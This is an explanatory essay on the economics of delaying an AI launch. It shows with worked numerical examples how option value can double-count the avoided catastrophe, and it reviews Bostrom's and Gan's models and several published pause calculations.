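Adding option value to the expected cost of an AI catastrophe usually counts the same catastrophe twice. An analyst who counts the avoided catastrophe as a benefit of delay already assumes that people will discover the danger in time, and quasi-option value is the value of that discovery. The two can be added only if the analyst also subtracts the expected cost of a catastrophe from the postponed launch.

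### A launch with a one-in-ten chance of disaster

Suppose that launching a powerful AI system gains 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 with probability 0.1, relative to never launching it. A government can launch now or wait. Waiting multiplies the value of everything that comes later by 0.85, which is about the effect of discounting at 3 percent a year for five and a half years. During the wait, researchers will find out for certain whether the system is safe.

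| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Going now, V(1) | (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 100) | 80 |
| Never, Vn(0) | nothing gained or lost | 0 |
| Postponing without learning, Vp(0) | 0.85 × 80 | 68 |
| Waiting with learning, Vl(0) | 0.85 × 0.9 × 100 | 76.5 |

Launching now is better by 3.5. Traeger's rule also favours launching, because the NPV of 80 exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value (8.5) and the simple option value (68).

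An analyst who lists the effects of delay one by one can easily reach the opposite answer. Waiting avoids the expected loss of 10 from launching an unsafe system, but it also reduces the expected gain by 13.5, from 90 to 76.5. The analyst then adds 8.5 for the option value of waiting.

| Effect of waiting | Faulty ledger | Correct ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the catastrophe risk of launching now | +10 | +10 |
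| Delays and shrinks the gain from a safe launch | −13.5 | −13.5 |
| Incurs the catastrophe risk of launching later | left out | −8.5 |
| Quasi-option value | +8.5 | +8.5 |
| Advantage of waiting | +5 | −3.5 |

The faulty ledger includes the same catastrophe twice, once in the 10 and again in the 8.5. Waiting avoids the catastrophe only because the government will learn whether the system is safe and refuse to launch it if it is not. The 8.5 is the value of that refusal, calculated as the expected loss of 10 multiplied by 0.85.

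An analyst who uses quasi-option value must start from a delay in which nobody learns anything. The government would still launch later, with the same one-in-ten chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 8.5 in today's terms. Delay alone is worth only 10 − 8.5 = 1.5, because it postpones the expected catastrophe without preventing it. Learning then removes the later loss, a gain of 8.5. This gain cancels the 8.5 already subtracted, so the analyst can also leave both out and count the full 10.

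The error changes the decision when the stakes are moderate. If an unsafe launch would lose L instead of 100, the faulty calculation favours waiting whenever L is above 73, but waiting is better only when L is above 135. An analyst who counts the risk of the postponed launch but forgets quasi-option value makes the opposite mistake. That calculation favours waiting only once L reaches 900, when launching now is worth nothing.

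### Imperfect tests

Researchers rarely learn anything this important for certain. Suppose they have a test that catches an unsafe system with probability s and wrongly fails a safe one with probability f. If the government abandons every system that fails, the test prevents an expected loss of 10s and gives up an expected gain of 90f, so

QOV = 0.85 × max{0, 10s − 90f}

The max appears because the government can ignore a test that would do more harm than good.

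| Chance that an unsafe system fails | Chance that a safe system fails | QOV | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.5 | 76.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 4.25 | 72.25 |
| 90% | 5% | 3.8 | 71.8 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 68 |
| No test | No test | 0 | 68 |

A test that is right 90 percent of the time is worth nothing here. There is a 9 percent chance that the system is unsafe and fails the test, and the same chance that it is safe and fails. Launching after a failed test is therefore equally likely to gain or lose 100, so it has the same expected value as stopping.

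The same test would be valuable if an unsafe launch lost 1,000. Launching now would then be worth −10, and waiting without the test would be worth 0, because the government would never launch. Waiting with the test would be worth 60.

The last row is a pause that teaches nothing. It leaves the government with 68 instead of 80, a loss of 12.

### Learning and safety progress

People who call for a pause often want time both to find out whether AI is safe and to make it safer. The gain from making it safer is part of the simple option value.

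Suppose the delay cuts the risk from 10 to 5 percent but reveals nothing. Launching later is worth 0.85 × (95 − 5) = 76.5, the same as waiting for perfect information about a system whose risk stays at 10 percent, but the quasi-option value is zero because nothing is learned.

| What the delay brings | Postponing without learning | Waiting with learning | QOV | Advantage over launching now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
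| Nothing | 68 | 68 | 0 | −12 |
| Perfect information | 68 | 76.5 | 8.5 | −3.5 |
| Half the risk | 76.5 | 76.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Both | 76.5 | 80.75 | 4.25 | +0.75 |

Neither perfect information nor halving the risk justifies waiting by itself, but the two together do. Each adds 8.5 to the value of a delay that brings nothing else, but together they add only 12.75, because the government has less to gain from a warning once safety work has halved the risk.

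An analyst who calculates each benefit separately and adds them therefore overstates the case for waiting by 4.25. If delay multiplied later value by 0.82 instead of 0.85, waiting for both benefits would be worth 77.9, and the government should launch. The separate figures would add up to 82, which would wrongly favor waiting.

### When should people alive today want superintelligence?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies a model of this kind to the interests of people now living. It assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would let medicine keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and that a failed launch would kill everybody. On these assumptions, launching is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette, because people who never take the risk will die anyway.

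In the model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 after a successful launch. If the choice is now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97 percent. Compared with never launching, a successful launch gains 1,360 years and a failed one loses 40. This ratio of 34 to 1, more than any assumption about delay, is why the acceptable risk in the model is so high.

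Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a success. If people launch immediately, the chance of catastrophe is p₀, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r. Expected remaining life for a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is life before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. The best plan is to wait until the risk has fallen to

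(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and to launch at once if it is already lower. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, this threshold is 18.6 percent. The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
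| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, launching now gives an expected 700 years of life, and waiting 9.4 years gives 910. The gain of 210 years comes entirely from safety progress, without which the same delay would reduce the expectation to 562 years. Nobody in this model learns whether a launch will succeed, so the quasi-option value is zero. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the full 210 years.

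With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best delay raises life expectancy by only ten months, from 1,120 years. The formula can therefore give a precise launch date even when following it gains little. Adding a 3 percent discount rate lengthens many of the delays, because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life more than the value of the next few decades. In the 20 percent case, the delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years.

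### How much of Bostrom's gain is information?

Bostrom also builds a version in which people can learn how dangerous the system is. When it first becomes available, they know only that its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work goes quickly at first, because researchers can now study the real system, and then slows down. Researchers run a test each time this work cuts the risk by another 20 percent. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails its test 30 percent of the time.

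When people can test the system, the best plan depends on the results. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In eight scenarios, Bostrom compares this plan with the best fixed pause without tests. Testing raises the value of the best plan in every scenario, by 0.06 to 3.58 percent.

This is a fair measure of quasi-option value, because people who run no tests also pause in all eight scenarios, like the planner in the land example whose immediate payoff was −5.

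In two of the scenarios, the system is available from the start, and we can compare the gain from tests with the whole gain from delay. Bostrom describes the testing model as including risk aversion, but the launch dates for people without tests match those of a risk-neutral planner who values a year of life equally before and after the launch, with a 3 percent discount rate. On those terms, the model's formulas give these values in discounted years of life:

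| Safety progress after the first 16 months | Launching at once | Best fixed pause | Best policy with tests | Share of the gain from information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year for five years, then 2% | 16.3 | 23.8 | 24.6 | 10% |
| 10% a year for five years, then 2% | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.5 | 8% |

Safety progress accounts for at least nine-tenths of the benefit of waiting. Option value is worth less than one discounted year in the model, so adding a large, separate allowance for it to the gain from a fixed pause would overstate the benefit.

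Testing can lengthen or shorten the delay. In the first row's scenario, it moves the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In the second, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Testing is still better in the second scenario, because people with reassuring results no longer have to wait as long as people without test results.

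Bostrom warns against reading much into the small percentages, because the model assumes infrequent tests that barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The model also leaves out that researchers could learn from real tests what to fix. Better tests would raise the information share, but only if those in charge would let the results change their decision.

### Pacing a laboratory without knowing how well safety research works

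*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, is about a regulator who wants to promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline that keeps delay short enough to stay ahead of a foreign rival. (Gan is not the Gans who modelled AI adoption.) The regulator must write the rules without knowing how much protection a month of safety research provides.

In the model, a leading laboratory divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between customers, research into stronger AI and safety research. The laboratory starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and at full speed takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. Operating the current AI and moving to a stronger one are both dangerous. Safety research builds up knowledge that permanently reduces both dangers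 by the same proportion.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard H, which makes the chance of catastrophe 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. A month's pause lowers the total hazard by about

mA − w

m is the proportion by which a month of safety research reduces later hazard, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of running the current model for another month. At the start of the 18 months, when the laboratory devotes its usual share of computing power to safety, mA − w = 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117.

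In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Both percentages are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce them. The 35-point fall is therefore an assumption and doesn't show that a real pause would work this well.

None of the 35-point fall is quasi-option value, because after the pause the laboratory repeats its original development path whatever researchers have found, and nobody decides whether to continue. The paper uses "learning" to mean the accumulation of safety knowledge, which makes later models less dangerous. Someone who credited the pause with the 35 points and then added an option value for "what we will learn" would count the safety research twice.

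If researchers learned nothing during the 12-month pause, it would add exposure to the current model, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 75.7 percent. This assumes that computing power doesn't grow during the pause. If it does, the laboratory passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster when it resumes, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing. That benefit could disappear if moving faster made each new model more dangerous.

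Gan's main plan puts all the laboratory's computing power into safety research for a year. The laboratory then repeats its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and uses the rest for safety. Under this plan, the laboratory can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan's central estimate. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers, who receive nothing for the first two and a half years, lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If productivity could be below 57 percent of the central estimate, no plan can guarantee both promises.

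Gan doesn't calculate a quasi-option value, but one could arise here. The year of safety research would give the regulator evidence about productivity. If the regulator learned that productivity was at least as high as the central estimate, the regulator could let the laboratory serve customers while catching up, and the five-year loss would be 5 percent instead of 13. The right to revise the plan would be worth that saving of 8 percentage points multiplied by the chance of learning this. The revised plan would stay within the ceiling but leave more risk than the strict plan, which leaves only 2 percent at the central estimate.

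A regulator who had this evidence before writing the rules could do slightly better. The laboratory would then spend only 7.5 months on safety research alone, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

### Do published sums for a pause add option value?

Expected-value calculations published in support of a pause generally leave out option value. One supporter puts the chance that superintelligence goes well at 50 percent if it arrives by 2034 and 70 percent if it is delayed until 2100. The supporter values a good outcome at $10²⁶, less 1 percent for the delay, and assumes a bad one costs $10¹⁸, the value of a trillion future lives. On these assumptions, the expected value of rushing is about $5 × 10²⁵ and that of pausing is about $6.9 × 10²⁵.

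This sum doesn't count the catastrophe twice, because the whole advantage of waiting comes from the extra 20 percentage points that the supporter expects from decades of research on how to control AI. In the sum, people still launch in 2100 with a 30 percent chance of failure, whatever they have learned by then.

Adding quasi-option value correctly would hardly change the result. If people in 2100 knew for certain whether the launch would fail, they could avoid an expected loss of 0.3 × 10¹⁸ dollars, about four billionths of the value of pausing. Because the loss is tiny beside the gain, a warning is useful mainly if researchers can then repair the system and launch a safe one, which would be safety progress.

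The argument therefore depends on the assumption about research, but the increase doesn't have to be as large as 20 points. If delay loses 1 percent of the value, an increase from 50 to 50.5 percent would be enough. A more serious objection is that the calculation assumes civilisation will survive until 2100 without superintelligence. With the 20-point increase, pausing still has the higher expected value unless the chance of a permanent collapse before then is above 28 percent.

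Another calculation estimates the value of delaying AI by one day. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing all ten billion people, a day's delay gives them an expected billion extra days of life in total. At 50 cents a day, roughly what an effective charity spends to save a day of life, the delay is worth $500 million. This estimate also omits option value, but it counts only the benefit of a later catastrophe, not the loss from delaying AI's gains. In the launch example, that benefit was 1.5 and the loss was 13.5.

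The delayed gains could easily be larger here too. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. Suppose a launch has a 90 percent chance of success, and success would immediately prevent those deaths. A day's delay then does more harm than good if each person saved would live at least another 18 years.

A third calculation, common in online debates, compares the deaths during a year's delay with the resulting fall in the risk of extinction. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. For people alive today, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points. This comparison treats every death as an equal loss, although people who die in a normal year are mostly older than those an extinction would kill. Again, the risk reduction already includes the benefit of whatever people expect to learn, so the calculation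 needs no separate term for option value.

### When waiting wins without an extra term

Large losses and real learning can justify waiting even in a calculation with no separate term for option value. In the launch example, a government that will learn for certain whether the system is safe should wait if an unsafe launch would lose more than 135. If the loss is 200, launching now is worth 70 and waiting is worth 76.5. The value of waiting doesn't depend on the size of the loss, because a government that learns the system is unsafe won't launch it.

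Weaker learning requires a larger loss. The table assumes that tests never fail a safe system:

| Chance that tests catch an unsafe system | Wait if an unsafe launch would lose more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 135 |
| 50% | 235 |
| 10% | 574 |
| 0% | Never worth waiting |

In the last row, the government should launch now if the loss is below 900 and never launch if it is above. A delay that neither provides information nor makes the system safer can't be better than both of these options, however large the loss. The table also assumes that researchers can test the system without launching it, which Acemoglu and Lensman assumed but Gans did not always assume.

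The size of the loss depends partly on whose losses are counted. Bostrom's short delays follow from counting only people alive today, who would each lose 40 years in a catastrophe. Also counting the people who would otherwise live in future centuries makes the loss far greater. Bostrom leaves that calculation for later work but points out that, in theory, even very long delays can be best on this view if they reduce the risk of extinction. Counting future people is a much stronger argument for caution than adding 8.5 to a sum that already includes it.

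The comparison also has to include other harms a pause might cause. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving development to less careful countries, moving it into military programmes, or building up unused computing power that makes later progress dangerously fast. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. With a loss of 200, waiting is better by 6.5, but an 8.5 percent chance that the government never launches even a safe system would cancel that advantage. When the loss was 100 and the delay both gave perfect information and halved the risk, a 1 percent chance would be enough.
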